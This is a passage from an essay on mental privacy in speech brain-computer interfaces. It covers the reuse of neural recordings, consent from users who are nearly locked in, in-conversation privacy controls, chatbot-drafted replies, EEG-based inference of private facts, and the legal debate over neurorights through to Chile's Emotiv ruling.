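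Anyone who has decoded these recordings since then has therefore used data the participants agreed to share, but the participants could not have known what later decoders would do. Zhang and colleagues, who built the decoder that turns brain activity into sentences with a single network, used 500 of T12's imagined sentences and 712 of T15's. First training the network on up to 367 hours of other recordings, about 98 from people and the rest from monkeys, cut the word error rate by 39% to 45% compared with training from scratch. Willett, the senior author of the original study, took part in this work. RuxyTrace, whose results SecurityLab reported in December 2026, used the same archive.

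An older set of T12's recordings, *Data for: A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, contains 12,100 sentences that she attempted to say. In a later contest using part of this dataset, a standard decoder had a word error rate of 9.76%, and the best entry from Zhang and colleagues reached 5.10% on the same sentences. Better software nearly halved the errors without any new recordings from T12. In a similar contest with T15's attempted speech, the error rate fell from 6.67% to 2.21%. *BrainWhisperer* (2026), which describes another decoder, reports that 466 teams entered that contest.

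These sentences came from a researcher's screen, so decoding them more accurately exposed nothing private. The same improvement could expose a lot of private information if it were applied to recordings of someone's daily life, such as those T15's home system saves unless he turns on its privacy mode.

Participant codes such as T12 also protect identities less well in these small implant studies than in a large study. The inner-speech paper gives each participant's age, sex, diagnosis and month of surgery, and Scientific American reports that roughly 90 people have received implants to control assistive devices over two decades. Olak and colleagues, who reused T12's older recordings, state that they did not try to identify her or link the data to other sources, but their commitment does not bind anyone else who uses the recordings.

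There is still a good case for sharing data. Outsiders can check a privacy safeguard only if they have recordings to test it on. Zhang and colleagues also list limited access to private human data among the obstacles to better decoders. The Transmitter's *How BCIs reveal the speaking brain* (2026) presents long-term implants as an opportunity to study how speech arises in everyday life. But everyday recordings are the most likely to contain private content, so permission to share scripted sessions shouldn't automatically extend to them.

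### Asking again when the decoder improves

A consent form can't list inferences that nobody can make yet. *Asking questions that matter* lists questions for people considering a neurotechnology trial, such as who will see their medical records and whether earlier participants felt unlike themselves. People considering a speech implant should also ask who may run a new decoder on their old recordings, whether anyone will tell them first, and whether they can refuse.

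Khajehnejad and colleagues, who work at the company Tether Evo, recommend letting users revise their permissions as models, interfaces and uses change. They propose separate choices for attempted and inner speech, text and audio output, conversational memory, and cloud processing.

Letting users revise their permissions mainly protects against someone recovering private content from stored signals. For example, a laboratory could ask the user again before running a more accurate decoder on old conversations, and treat no answer as a refusal. But the user then has to keep making decisions. T15 averages 56 words a minute, so a 100-word discussion of a new decoder takes him less than two minutes. It would have taken about 17 minutes with the head-steered mouse he used before. Researchers should therefore ask only a few yes-or-no questions, and leave time for anyone who wants to say more.

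A later refusal also has limited reach. An archive can take down a file, but not the copies that other people have already downloaded.

### Controls during a conversation

Khajehnejad and colleagues also recommend a voluntary push-to-talk signal. The participants in the inner-speech study already used a similar signal to mark the end of a sentence. T12 pressed a button, T15 selected one on a screen with an eye tracker, and T16 looked at a researcher, who pressed the button for her.

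Push-to-talk keeps thoughts between messages off the screen and out of the synthetic voice. It keeps them out of stored recordings only if the system also stops saving data when the user isn't talking. Like the thought keyword, it doesn't block stray thoughts in the middle of a message.

The review suggests combining push-to-talk with confirmation when the decoder's confidence is low or a mistake would be serious. Confirmation can keep the system from speaking a private thought aloud, but it doesn't affect what the system stores.

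The decoder's confidence is a poor guide to which sentences are private. Confidence reflects how well the words fit the brain activity and the language model, so low confidence should flag many misreadings. But a clearly decoded private thought could score highly, because the user did think those words. The system might still ask for confirmation if it detected that a sentence could have serious consequences, but it would have to predict what matters to that user. Someone worried mainly about leaks might prefer to confirm every sentence when other people are in the room.

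To see how much this would slow a user down, suppose they produce ten-word sentences at 56 words a minute. Suppose also that opening and closing the gate takes two seconds in total, and that reading and approving a sentence takes three.

| Control | Seconds per sentence | Words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 56 |
| Confirming one sentence in five | 11.3 | 53 |
| Push-to-talk | 12.7 | 47 |
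| Confirming every sentence | 13.7 | 44 |
| Push-to-talk and confirming every sentence | 15.7 | 38 |

The delay matters more for short replies. At this speed, saying "yes" takes about a second, and push-to-talk would nearly triple that. Khajehnejad and colleagues point out that people often pause for only a few hundred milliseconds between turns, so the conversation may have moved on before the answer arrives. For someone who produces six words a minute, the extra effort of push-to-talk might matter, but two more seconds per sentence hardly would.

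A separate permission for inner speech would let users who attempt to speak rule out the decoding of silent words. This works only if the decoder can distinguish inner speech from attempted speech, and Kunz and colleagues have tested their method for this only on recordings. Attempted speech also takes more effort than inner speech, so some users may reasonably accept a higher risk of leaks to tire less.

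Choosing text without audio takes less effort and keeps a thought the user didn't mean to share from being heard across the room, but other people then have to read the screen.

Memory permissions limit what a system can later combine or reveal. Khajehnejad and colleagues suggest that conversation history may be useful for minutes, personal vocabulary for days and stable preferences for months. They want users to be able to inspect, correct and delete whatever the system keeps. Deletion can also create work for users, who may have to correct the system again if it deletes the unusual name of a grandchild.

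None of these controls stops a system from inferring something before the user is aware of it, but users could decide in advance which kinds of inference to allow. Synchron's users, for example, could choose whether the system may look for the signal that they are about to select the wrong option. If they refused, they would have to correct more mistakes themselves. *Human Factors in Brain–Computer Interfaces* (2026) similarly recommends limiting the purposes for which developers use neural data, and deciding at the design stage when users can veto an action or take over.

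*BrainWhisperer* argues that users already have control because decoding requires their cooperation, and they can disrupt it by counting silently or keeping up an inner monologue. This is weak reassurance for someone with an implant in the motor cortex, where a decoder can pick up the counting too.

### Consent from people who are nearly locked in

T17, who depends on a ventilator and can move only his eyes, gave informed consent. Eye movements are enough to answer yes or no, but they are slow for raising an objection nobody has asked about.

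A helper can also misread an answer. If the helper reads each answer correctly 90% of the time and the errors are independent, asking the question five times and taking the majority answer raises the accuracy to about 99%. Some of the questions should reverse the wording so that "yes" means refusal. Otherwise, a helper who tends to see "yes" will make the same mistake every time.

The BCI is a poor way to get consent for its own use. Its language model may turn an unclear signal into a common, agreeable reply, and someone who wants to stop because the decoder misrepresents them would have to say so through that decoder. Answering with eye movements avoids this problem, but some people with ALS eventually lose those too. Kunz and colleagues suggest that attempted speech may still work for people who are completely locked in. If so, the implant could become a person's only means of agreeing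 to its use or asking someone to turn it off.

People whose disease progresses slowly can record their wishes while they still have another way to communicate. They could specify, for instance, who may read their transcripts and when someone should turn the device off. These instructions help, but people may feel differently once the implant is their only way to talk.

### Caregivers who operate the device

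T15's care partners connect his equipment every morning. Khajehnejad and colleagues expect implants to add to caregivers' work through charging, device management and software updates. Someone who accepts an update to keep the device running may also accept a decoder that can extract more from the user's old recordings.

A user may want to complain about their caregiver, so a sensible arrangement would let caregivers start the device, stop it and fix faults, but not read old conversations or change permissions. A user who can't communicate could then be stuck with a wrong setting, so a clinician or another trusted person might need emergency access, with a record of each use.

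T16's arrangement with the researcher has a similar weakness. Her button worked only when someone was watching and understood her look. In a laboratory that person is always there, but at home she might have to wait for someone to come into the room before she could stop the decoder.

### When a chatbot drafts the reply

Neuralink has combined its BCI with the chatbot Grok. Scientific American reports that Grok suggests and drafts replies for one non-verbal volunteer, who can produce synthetic speech at normal conversational speed. Matt Angle, chief executive of Paradromics, describes AI as an "interesting dial" that lets users trade agency for speed.

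If a chatbot writes a sentence and the user only selects it, nearly all of the wording comes from the chatbot. Choosing one of four suggested replies requires at most two bits of information from the user, while a 60-character sentence written from scratch contains roughly 60 bits, based on the mathematician Claude Shannon's estimate of about one bit per character of English.

A system that needs only a choice between four options could protect some of the user's privacy, because it can work with a simple click and doesn't have to decode inner speech. But the chatbot needs the other person's words to draft a relevant reply, so it also captures the speech of people who may be unaware of it.

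Confirmation protects users less against a system's influence on their thinking than against leaks. A user who approves a draft has agreed to send it, but may have chosen it because it was close enough and a better answer would have taken another minute. Farahany worries that a chatbot involved in everything a person says would gradually change how they think. Angle asks whether users would feel detached from what the system does, or come to believe it was what they had wanted all along. Neither offers data on this. Researchers could test for these effects by asking users to answer some questions before they see any drafts, then comparing those answers with the ones they choose from a list.

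Khajehnejad and colleagues recommend describing such output as "co-expression" instead of transcription. Their proposed interface would distinguish words supported by brain activity from words the model supplied, and let users undo mistakes quickly or limit completions. Undoing text is easy before the voice speaks it, but much less useful afterwards. A user might therefore allow completions when chatting with friends but turn them off when talking to a doctor or lawyer.

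### Local decoding and deletion

Khajehnejad and colleagues recommend decoding on the device where feasible, so that raw brain data never reaches a company's servers. This makes it harder for the company, or anyone who breaks into its systems, to recover private content later, but a private thought could still appear on the user's screen.

Decoding on the device may not reduce accuracy much, even though Zhang and colleagues say that larger language models can't run there. In their tests, smaller language models generally made fewer errors than larger ones when labelled recordings were scarce. The older design, which decodes phonemes and then assembles words, also did better than feeding brain activity directly into a language model. On T15's attempted speech, the older design had an error rate of 4.06%, compared with 11.06% for the direct approach, and took about 0.24 seconds per sentence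 instead of 0.95.

These results suggest that users can get good accuracy without sending their signals to a huge model in the cloud. They don't show that the same decoder would work live, because the network used the whole recording of a sentence, including activity that came after each word. Zhang and colleagues expect a version that uses only past activity to be somewhat less accurate. *BrainWhisperer* describes a lighter decoder designed for local use.

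Deletion has to cover more than the original voltage recordings. Speech decoders work from a compact summary of each electrode's signal, so a company could delete the full recording and still keep everything needed to decode the speech. Decoded text, backups and copies held by research partners can also reveal private content. A decoder trained on the recordings may also retain some information about them, and removing that information could require retraining the decoder without them.

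Deleting everything could also make the BCI worse, because T15's improved decoder was trained on his earlier sessions. One compromise would be to keep sessions in which the user copied sentences from a screen and delete ordinary conversations after a few days. Researchers would need to measure how much this reduces accuracy, particularly for names and informal speech that rarely appear in those sentences.

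### EEG recorded for another purpose

EEG headsets pick up much less than implants, but many thousands of people already use them. The recordings can be used to answer questions unrelated to the app the wearer chose.

In 2012, Ivan Martinovic and colleagues used inexpensive consumer headsets to narrow down private facts about people from their brain responses. They relied on a response that peaks about 300 milliseconds after someone sees something that stands out to them, such as a familiar face. They showed people images related to private facts, including their bank and PIN, and looked for the images that produced the strongest response. On average, this reduced uncertainty about these facts by about 15% to 40% compared with random guessing. For a secret with ten equally likely answers, a 15% reduction leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice between seven answers, and a 40% reduction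 leaves about as much as a choice between four.

An attacker would therefore still have had to guess, and would have needed to control what the person saw, which a game or an advertisement could make possible. *BrainPhone* (2026) describes a passive attack that uses consumer headsets to infer speech and identity. Passive attacks are harder to notice because the attacker only observes signals, without having to show the wearer anything.

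Someone who wore a headset every workday to track their concentration could match the 49 hours of recordings in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* within a couple of weeks. Training a decoder on the wearer's recordings would also require a record of what they read.

Company policies do little to prevent such reuse. In 2024, the non-profit Neurorights Foundation analysed the data policies of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies. Scientific American reports that nearly all had complete control over the data their users provided, so most could use it as they pleased, including by selling it. The review covered only policies, so it isn't evidence that the companies actually sell brain data. But users who accept such a policy have no assurance that others won't later use their meditation recordings to work out what holds their attention.

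In 2018, neuroethicist Marcello Ienca and colleagues found that most consumer BCIs didn't use secure channels to share data. Ienca told Scientific American in 2025 that he believed this had not changed. He and Farahany are particularly concerned about companies combining brain data with other digital records to infer someone's mental health or political views. Users could consent to being recorded without being told about those combinations.

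### What users say about privacy

Studies of users' views are small, and some predate the current speech implants. Schicktanz, Amelung and Rieger (2015), in *Qualitative assessment of patients’ attitudes and expectations toward BCIs*, interviewed ten people with chronic conditions who might benefit from a BCI. Kögel, Jox and Friedrich (2020), in *What is it like to use a BCI?*, interviewed nine people who had used one for medical reasons.

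*Ethical implications of neurotechnology in industry-academia partnerships* reports interviews with 16 patients and research participants. They generally supported sharing neural data, but seven had concerns. Some wanted to know exactly what data other organisations would receive, especially if it included information about their emotions or thoughts, and how those organisations would protect it. One 60-year-old man worried that companies might interpret data in whatever way helped get a product to market, or hide the product's problems. He still thought most partnerships between companies and universities were valuable.

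He is partly concerned about honesty, which encryption and deletion can't guarantee. Deleting data too early could even make it harder for outsiders to find out that a device didn't work as promised.

*Using brain-computer interfaces* (2019) describes a study in which researchers asked 15 people with brain-stimulating implants how they would feel about a version controlled by their own brain signals. Participants said they would need to trust researchers more to keep their data secure, and that they found it difficult to understand all the risks. There was also a concern that other people might hold the device responsible for what its user said or did. If someone speaks through a BCI, for example, friends could dismiss a sincere but unwelcome remark as a decoding error.

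People who agree to interviews about neurotechnology, or to brain surgery for a trial, may be more comfortable sharing data than those who decline. Their answers also depend on what they think a decoder can read. The way users operate their controls might be better evidence than their answers. Researchers could measure how often people turn on a privacy mode and how long they leave it on, without recording what they were thinking at the time.

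## Whether mental privacy needs protection of its own

A privacy mode protects users only if the people who run the device honour it, and users may need some way to compel them to do so. Scholars disagree about whether existing rights provide that. Some want new human rights for the mind, while others think the general right to privacy already protects it. A newer argument is that protection should depend on what a decoder reads, particularly on whether the user meant to communicate it.

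### The case for new rights

*Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017) proposed rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Proposed rights of this kind are called neurorights. Mental privacy bears most directly on unintended capture, because mental integrity and psychological continuity mainly concern technology that alters the brain.

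Ienca and Andorno treat privacy as an ability as well as a right. People decide by thinking what to share, such as who gets their phone number, but a brain recording can collect information before they can filter it. Ordinary privacy rules protect information that people record or share, but information in the brain is hard to separate from the activity that produces it, a difficulty Ienca and Andorno call the "inception problem". They conclude that the law should protect the activity itself, including signals that people don't consciously control.

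Ienca and Andorno also answer the objection that new rights weaken existing ones, a problem lawyers call rights inflation. They use a test from the legal scholar Philip Alston, under which a new human right should reflect an important value, fit with existing rights without repeating them, be capable of winning wide international agreement, and be precise enough to create clear duties. They think their four rights pass. As a precedent, they cite a 1997 United Nations declaration that recognised a right nobody had needed before genetic testing, the right not to know one's own genetic information.

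The right to mental privacy that Ienca and Andorno propose would have exceptions. They see a preliminary case for scanning a suspect's brain without consent if the crime is serious and a court issues a warrant. They quote the bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe, who would forbid this even with a court order and make the skull "a domain of absolute privacy". Ienca and Andorno leave open whether a scan of someone's memories resembles a blood sample, which courts can often compel, or testimony against oneself, which they can't.

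Rafael Yuste is the best-known campaigner for neurorights. He is a neuroscientist at Columbia University and directed the initiative that became the Neurorights Foundation. In his most recent paper on the subject, *Mental privacy* (2025), he and Szoszkiewicz call neural data "fundamentally distinct" because it can expose thoughts, emotions and health risks, including some that the person isn't aware of. International law treats freedom of thought as absolute, so they argue that data from which thoughts can be inferred should have the same protection.

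This last step is too broad. It would also apply to emails and facial expressions, since people infer thoughts from those too. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste avoid this problem by limiting the protection to neural data, but the limit is oddly drawn. They count muscle signals that reflect intended movements as neural data, so a sentence written with Meta's wristband would get special protection, while the same sentence typed on a keyboard would not.

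### Cognitive liberty

Farahany prefers a broader right, cognitive liberty, which she told JMIR's *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* would protect self-determination, freedom of thought and mental privacy together. The term is older than today's decoders. Scientific American's *New Neurotechnology Is Blurring the Lines around Mental Privacy* traces it to the Center for Cognitive Liberty & Ethics, which the campaigners Wrye Sententia and Richard Boire founded in 1999.

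Farahany's examples involve employers and governments more than hospitals. In an essay for TIME, she imagines an office worker whose computer logs their brain activity and tells them to take a break as a deadline approaches. In *The Last Fortress*, an extract from her book *The Battle for Your Brain*, she warns that governments able to track what people think could punish them for their thoughts.

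Cognitive liberty covers influence as well as exposure. Muse's late-night nudges involve both, because learning when a user is easiest to persuade affects their privacy and acting on it affects their self-determination. A right to mental privacy alone might not cover the nudging.

Cognitive liberty can also support using a risky device. One influential definition includes a right to change one's own mental states with neurotechnology as well as a right to refuse it. Someone with ALS who wants an inner-speech BCI, knowing that it might reveal more than they intend, could appeal to this right against a regulator who wanted to ban the device to protect its users. Ienca and Andorno consider only the right to refuse.

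### The case that existing rights are enough

That definition comes from Jan Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar at the University of Hamburg and a sharp critic of neurorights. In *Novel Neurorights*, Bublitz (2022) accepts that neurotechnology can violate human rights. He mainly criticizes five new rights proposed by Yuste's initiative: mental privacy, personal identity, free will, equal access to mental augmentation, and protection from algorithmic bias.

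Bublitz applies the same test from Alston and reaches the opposite result. A right to free will would require courts to settle a question that philosophers have debated for centuries. A right to personal identity could refer to someone's character, their sense of self or their group membership. Of the five rights, he finds only mental privacy precise enough to use, but he considers it redundant. He asks why privacy of the mind should need a separate right when privacy of the bedroom does not. Legislators write human rights in general terms to cover unforeseen cases, and the 1890 article that founded American privacy law already described a right to decide how far one's "thoughts, sentiments, and emotions" reach other people.

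New rights also have drawbacks, because they limit what elected governments can do. Bublitz warns that strict controls on neural data could obstruct useful research, and that strong mental privacy could keep evidence from the courts. He rejects a comparison between selling brain data and selling organs, and asks why a company shouldn't buy recordings from consumers to improve a brain-controlled game. One reason is that the sellers can't know how much they are revealing, since a better decoder may later extract more from the same recordings. But genetic data may also reveal more as analysis improves, which supports his view that brain data belong with other sensitive information.

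He forecast that neurotechnology would need about another decade before it raised widespread human rights concerns. Decoding has advanced quickly since then, but speech BCIs still have only about ten users. The forecast could yet prove right for implants, in which case lawmakers would have until about 2032 to legislate as carefully as he wants.

Bublitz says it is hard to see which actual case would come out differently if the proposed rights existed, so a legal case would probably change his mind sooner than a new decoder would. Criminal investigations may offer an example. *Forensic Brain-Reading and Mental Privacy in European Human Rights Law*, which he co-wrote, finds that European human rights law doesn't rule out every use of brain-reading on suspects without their consent. Anyone who thinks such scans are always wrong will see a gap in the law. But Ienca and Andorno's right to mental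 privacy might not close it, because a warrant could override that right too. An absolute right like Wolpe's would change the outcome, but it would exclude the evidence even in the most serious cases.

Many specialists share Bublitz's view. According to *Chile’s 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment*, a September 2026 paper, the dominant position is that existing rights already apply to most foreseeable uses of neurotechnology. Susie Alegre, a human rights lawyer, told JMIR that adding new rights doesn't make sense, because calling for them is first of all a claim about the rights people already have.

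### Judging brain data by context

Susser and Cabrera (2023), in *Brain Data in Context*, make a different objection, more about the data than the law. They argue that the data phones and websites collect are, like brain data, especially revealing, that people can't consciously control them, and that nobody knows what they might reveal later. Advocates of new rights usually make these claims about brain data. Much of what people do online is habitual, and Facebook developed tools to infer when teenagers felt anxious or overwhelmed. Hiding one's behaviour may even be harder than hiding one's brain activity, since few people wear brain sensors.

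Susser and Cabrera prefer Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. When a new technology changes a flow, they first compare it with the old norm and then ask whether the change harms the purpose of the setting. Suppose a clinic starts using an app that sends patients' answers to a cloud company. The company is a new recipient, which is a warning sign, and the change is harmful if it stops patients from confiding in their doctors. A brain scan can raise the same problem, so they call the privacy concerns "urgent but not novel". They also fear that a separate campaign for brain data would divide people who should be defending privacy together.

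Contextual integrity is harder to apply to a silent thought. Susser and Cabrera say that no norms yet govern the circulation of brain data, so they move straight to harm. But there is arguably a very old norm that thoughts stay private until the thinker expresses them. On that reading, a speech BCI that prints a stray thought breaks a norm as clearly as a doctor who gossips about a patient. The theory would then support strong protection for inner speech without any new right.

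Susser and Cabrera qualify their conclusion with "at least for now", and some of their evidence is now out of date. They wrote in 2023 that brain recordings reveal little about mental life unless combined with other measures. Decoders still need such measures for training, but a trained decoder can work from the brain signal alone. The comparison with behavioural data has held up better, given what language models can now infer from ordinary messages.

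### Protecting inferences from any sensor

If phones and brain sensors can reveal the same things, the law could protect the inferred information and focus less on the device. Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024) propose this in *Beyond neural data*, using the category "cognitive biometrics". It includes neural data and any other data from the body, such as heart rate or eye movements, that someone could process to infer a mental state, including thoughts, emotions, desires and intentions.

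They reviewed the privacy policies of 17 brands of BCIs, headsets and fitness wearables. All the BCI and fitness companies said they collected such data in at least some circumstances. Most of the headset makers either said the same or had policies vague enough to allow it. A law limited to neural data would not cover much of this data. They recommend explicit consent, limits on what companies collect and why, rights to see and correct data, and strong security. They point out that a right to correct data makes more sense for a wrong inference than for a raw brain signal.

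An obvious objection is that the category is too broad, since almost any measurement of the body could reveal something about a person's mood. Magee and colleagues answer that laws on fingerprints and face recognition also have unclear edges, and that regulators can issue guidance. Their answer deals with borderline sensors, but regulators would have to revise the guidance whenever somebody found a new way to infer a mental state from old data.

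The proposal is also narrower than its reasoning. Its definition requires data from biometric devices or other body sensors, so it would probably not cover an assistant that infers an unspoken goal from emails. Magee and colleagues chose this limit to give lawmakers a clearer standard. But if the harm comes from the inference, an inference from a pulse doesn't seem to deserve more protection than the same inference from a message.

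### The argument from communicative intent

In October 2026, Sankaran and Chiong suggested examining the brain signals a decoder reads before deciding how concerned to be. They describe a tension between two goals, restoring speech to people who have lost it and protecting everyone from surveillance of their thoughts. They argue that how well a decoder serves each goal depends partly on whether the signals it reads carry communicative intent, the purpose of conveying something to someone.

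Speech begins in the brain as a pattern of meaning spread across much of the cortex. The brain turns that pattern into words and then sounds, and the motor cortex finally directs the tongue, lips, jaw and larynx. A person who speaks English and Chinese has roughly the same concept of "woman" in both languages, so the brain activity that represents its meaning should be similar in either one. The motor commands differ because the two words sound different.

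Sankaran and Chiong say that late-stage signals, which move the mouth, generally accompany a deliberate attempt to speak. Some of the neurons involved are only two connections away from the vocal tract. Early-stage signals, which represent meaning, also occur when someone watches a film, listens to a friend or thinks privately. A decoder trained on those signals while someone was trying to communicate might keep working when they weren't. Sankaran and Chiong don't regard every signal of meaning as private, but they argue that such a signal doesn't give the same assurance that the person wanted to share it.

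Sankaran and Chiong oppose supporting only motor decoders and banning the rest. Some strokes damage the speech-motor cortex itself, as do some forms of ALS and of primary progressive aphasia, a disease that gradually destroys language. People with this damage may need a decoder that reads earlier stages of speech production. A ban would protect privacy but could leave them without a decoder that works.

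The authors want ethical assessment to be based on communicative intent and neuroscientists to study that intent directly. They suggest that journalists ask where in the brain the signals came from, whether the researchers checked that the decoder ignores signals without communicative intent, and whether people with speech disabilities helped design the system.

### Whether inner speech undermines the distinction

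Kunz and colleagues found that inner speech also appears in the motor cortex, though more weakly, which complicates this argument. Sankaran and Chiong acknowledge this, call the question unsettled, and conclude that anatomy alone is unlikely to separate signals that serve communication from those that would allow surveillance. They therefore support neither a general preference for motor decoders nor a ban on semantic ones.

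The findings rule out a strict distinction, in which the motor cortex is inactive unless someone tries to speak. The difference is one of degree, and its importance depends on how often people think in words. Suppose someone attempts 200 phrases a day and silently says another 1,000, and a decoder responds to 95% of the attempts.

| Share of silent phrases that trigger the decoder | Attempted phrases in the output | Silent phrases in the output | Share of output never meant as speech |
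|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 0.5% | 190 | 5 | 3% |

In the first case, the decoder is 19 times as likely to respond to an attempt as to a silent phrase, yet a fifth of its output is unintended. A signal typical of attempted speech can still be weak evidence that the person was trying to speak on a particular occasion. The difference between attempts and silent phrases could also shrink as better electrodes pick up fainter patterns.

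The motor-intent dimension offers a sharper boundary because it separates attempted from inner speech regardless of the word. But people sometimes mutter to themselves with no wish to communicate, and someone using an inner-speech BCI wants to communicate without attempting to speak. All three people who tried such a system preferred it to attempted speech. For them, a decoder in the motor cortex has the same weakness that Sankaran and Chiong find in decoders of meaning, because no known feature of the signal shows which silent sentences are meant as messages.

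Researchers could look for a signal that distinguishes inner speech meant for others from private inner speech. They could ask a BCI user to say the same sentence silently as a message to someone in the room and as a note to themselves, in random order. If a decoder could tell the two apart without relying on the words, engineers could build a gate based on communicative intent. If it couldn't, users of inner-speech BCIs would still need a keyword or a switch.

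Even the idea of intent becomes unclear when people misspeak. Sankaran and Chiong give the example of slips of the tongue, where someone means one word but their brain prepares another. If a user means "sister" but starts to say "mister", a motor decoder that prints "mister" has correctly decoded the attempted speech but not the word the user meant. They admit that communicative intent is "still a hazy notion".

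Their questions for journalists work better than a simple rule about brain areas. The signals in the inner-speech study came from the motor cortex, so asking about their source would have made the study sound reassuring. A journalist would have found the problem by asking whether a decoder trained on attempted speech also responds to other signals, because Kunz and colleagues found that it did.

### What the commentaries add

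The *Hastings Center Report* published both the argument and two replies to it. In one, Ienca welcomes the focus on intent but thinks it covers only half of mental privacy. In what he calls the narrow sense, it concerns what someone is thinking, feeling or intending at a given moment. In the broad sense, it concerns what others can infer statistically from brain data, such as a person's risk of depression, without decoding any thoughts.

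A speech BCI could respect the first and violate the second. It might output only sentences its user meant to say, while the recordings also showed how fast their disease was progressing or whether their memory was declining. Ienca therefore wants different rules for each. Decoding thoughts would require consent for a particular purpose. For statistical inferences, regulators would ask whether the use matched the reason for collecting the data, and whether it was necessary and proportionate.

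The boundary between the two is not always clear. The classifier used to identify T16's memorised arrows was meant to read a present thought, but it produced only a weak probability, much like a risk score. Muse's guesses about unspoken goals don't fit either sense well, because they concern mental states but come from messages. Ienca's rules are still useful if regulators apply both in unclear cases.

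Lavazza (2026) argues in *Promises but Also Perils* that even if a speech BCI decodes only what its user means to say, the research behind it teaches people which signals are informative and how to read them. He compares this to a case in which only a powerful new explosive could free a group trapped in an underground shelter. Rescuers would have good reason to develop it, but what happened to it afterwards would matter to everyone else. He accepts that speech decoding differs from explosives in many ways, and that adapting a device for surveillance would take substantial further research.

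A published method can't be locked away like an explosive, which weakens his analogy. Controls would have to focus on what researchers can still restrict, such as recordings, trained decoders and the devices themselves. Lavazza suggests stricter conditions for testing or using a decoder outside its original medical purpose, with international standards so that companies can't avoid those conditions by moving abroad.

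He also separates the risks patients can accept for themselves from those they can accept for others. Someone may reasonably choose an inner-speech BCI because it is less tiring, even if it sometimes picks up speech they meant to keep private. That choice doesn't permit the company to keep the recordings indefinitely, and the patient can't accept the risk for people who may later face a similar device at work. Lavazza thinks researchers, funders and regulators should take responsibility for those wider risks, so that patients don't have to give up speech to protect everyone else.

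### Whether neural data differ in kind from behaviour

Much of the disagreement is about whether brain recordings reveal things that nothing else could. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste think they do, while Bublitz, Susser and Cabrera regard the recordings as another kind of sensitive data. Ienca and Andorno are closer to the sceptics on this than their proposal suggests. They acknowledge that interrogation and lie detectors threatened mental privacy long before brain scanners, and describe the change as one of degree.

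Researchers could measure that degree by giving one model a volunteer's messages, location and heart rate, and another model the same data plus brain recordings. Both models would then try to answer private questions about the volunteer, and the researchers would check the results against the volunteer's own answers. If the brain recordings added little, advocates would have less reason to treat them separately. If they added a lot, Susser and Cabrera would have to reconsider the position they hold "at least for now".

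Whether mental privacy needs protection of its own may well depend on what is being inferred. Behaviour already reveals a good deal about lasting traits such as age or illness, so brain data may add little. But a silent count, or a reply that someone decides not to send, may leave no trace in behaviour. This would favour special protection for passing thoughts and ordinary rules for nearly everything else.

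### Whether the harm lies in access or in use

Ienca thinks reading someone's thoughts is wrong whatever happens next, much as reading their diary is. Lavazza adds that people need somewhere to try out ideas they may later reject, and that others could mistake a passing thought for a conviction. Ienca thinks the harm from statistical profiles comes mainly from what people do with them, such as refusing someone insurance. Susser and Cabrera also judge a flow of data by who receives it and how it affects the setting.

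These views lead to different safeguards. A company could keep recordings under strict rules if the problem is how they are used, but shouldn't have them if the problem is access. Access needs a careful definition, though, because a keyword unlock has to process silent sentences to find the keyword, and few people would call that a violation if the system immediately discarded them. Harm seems to require that a person learns the content, or that a system keeps it or acts on it.

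Private thoughts can also leak without an intruder. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, a review, notes that a common definition of mental privacy covers only intrusion and data collection by other people. It proposes extending the definition to cover speech that a poor decoder outputs against the user's will. This is sensible, because a user whose synthetic voice speaks a private remark in front of family has lost control of the thought, even though the family did nothing wrong.

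Evidence can settle part of this dispute. Lavazza cites a proposal to study whether regular users of neurotechnology learn to restrain their own thoughts. Researchers could tell one group of headset wearers that nobody would see their recordings, and tell another that a stranger would view the recordings but not act on them. If the second group reported thinking less freely, access would do harm even without misuse. If only the threat of consequences had an effect, the case for focusing on how recordings are used would be stronger. No experiment could show whether it is wrong to read someone's thoughts if they never find out and there are no consequences.

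### Whether early alarm protects people or delays treatment

Szoszkiewicz and Yuste want lawmakers to act before the science is certain if there is credible evidence of serious or irreversible harm. Their options include risk assessments, monitoring of consumer headsets, and temporary bans on the most controversial technologies. They also warn against alarmism and excessive regulation. Lavazza similarly argues that a technology is easier to shape before companies and customers depend on it.

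Delaying intent-reading systems would leave people who can't speak reliant on existing communication aids, which Sankaran and Chiong report generally produce fewer than 15 words a minute, compared with 150 to 200 in fluent speech. They criticise news coverage that presents mind reading as an established fact, because it glosses over technical obstacles and makes surveillance seem inevitable. But they don't dismiss the fear of surveillance. In the 1970s, the US government funded research on using psychosurgery and electrical brain stimulation to control urban unrest. The research treated Black people's brains as the cause of the violence. Civil rights groups opposed it, and several states later regulated psychosurgery. People with that history have reason to object before a technology is in wide use.

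Whether precaution delays treatment depends on the rule. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste suggest regulating consumer headsets as medical devices, which would hardly affect speech implants, since medical regulators already oversee them. A ban on sharing neural data, which they mention as a hard-line option, would do more damage. It would have kept the inner-speech recordings out of the public archive, where other teams used them to build better decoders and test the keyword unlock.

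Supporters of early rules should reconsider if, after a rule took effect, trials started later or recruited fewer people and there was no sign that the rule had prevented any misuse. Those who would rather wait should reconsider if an employer, insurer or police force obtained recordings from a speech implant and used them against the person recorded. A rule adopted then would be too late for that person, which is a reason to adopt the least burdensome protections first. An off switch that users can operate themselves and a limit on how long companies keep everyday recordings would probably delay few patients, even if the fears turn out to be exaggerated.

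## What current laws cover and miss

Most legislators who want to protect brain recordings have added neural data, meaning information obtained by measuring the nervous system, to privacy laws. Their definitions of the term differ, so whether a recording gets special protection can depend on which definition applies. Nearly all of these laws regulate what companies do with data, so they offer little protection to a user whose implant speaks a private thought aloud.

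### Chile's amendment and the Emotiv ruling

Chile was the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. A 2021 amendment requires the law to give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it. The amendment defines neither term and doesn't mention any particular kind of device.

Chile's Supreme Court applied the country's neurorights amendment in August 2023, in a case about Emotiv's consumer EEG headset. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, used the headset with a free licence. Emotiv stored his recordings in its cloud, but he couldn't export them without a paid licence. The company argued that he had accepted its terms and that it used only anonymised data for research. The court held that research required his specific consent, which he hadn't given by accepting general terms. It ordered Emotiv to delete his data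 and told the health and customs authorities to assess the headset.

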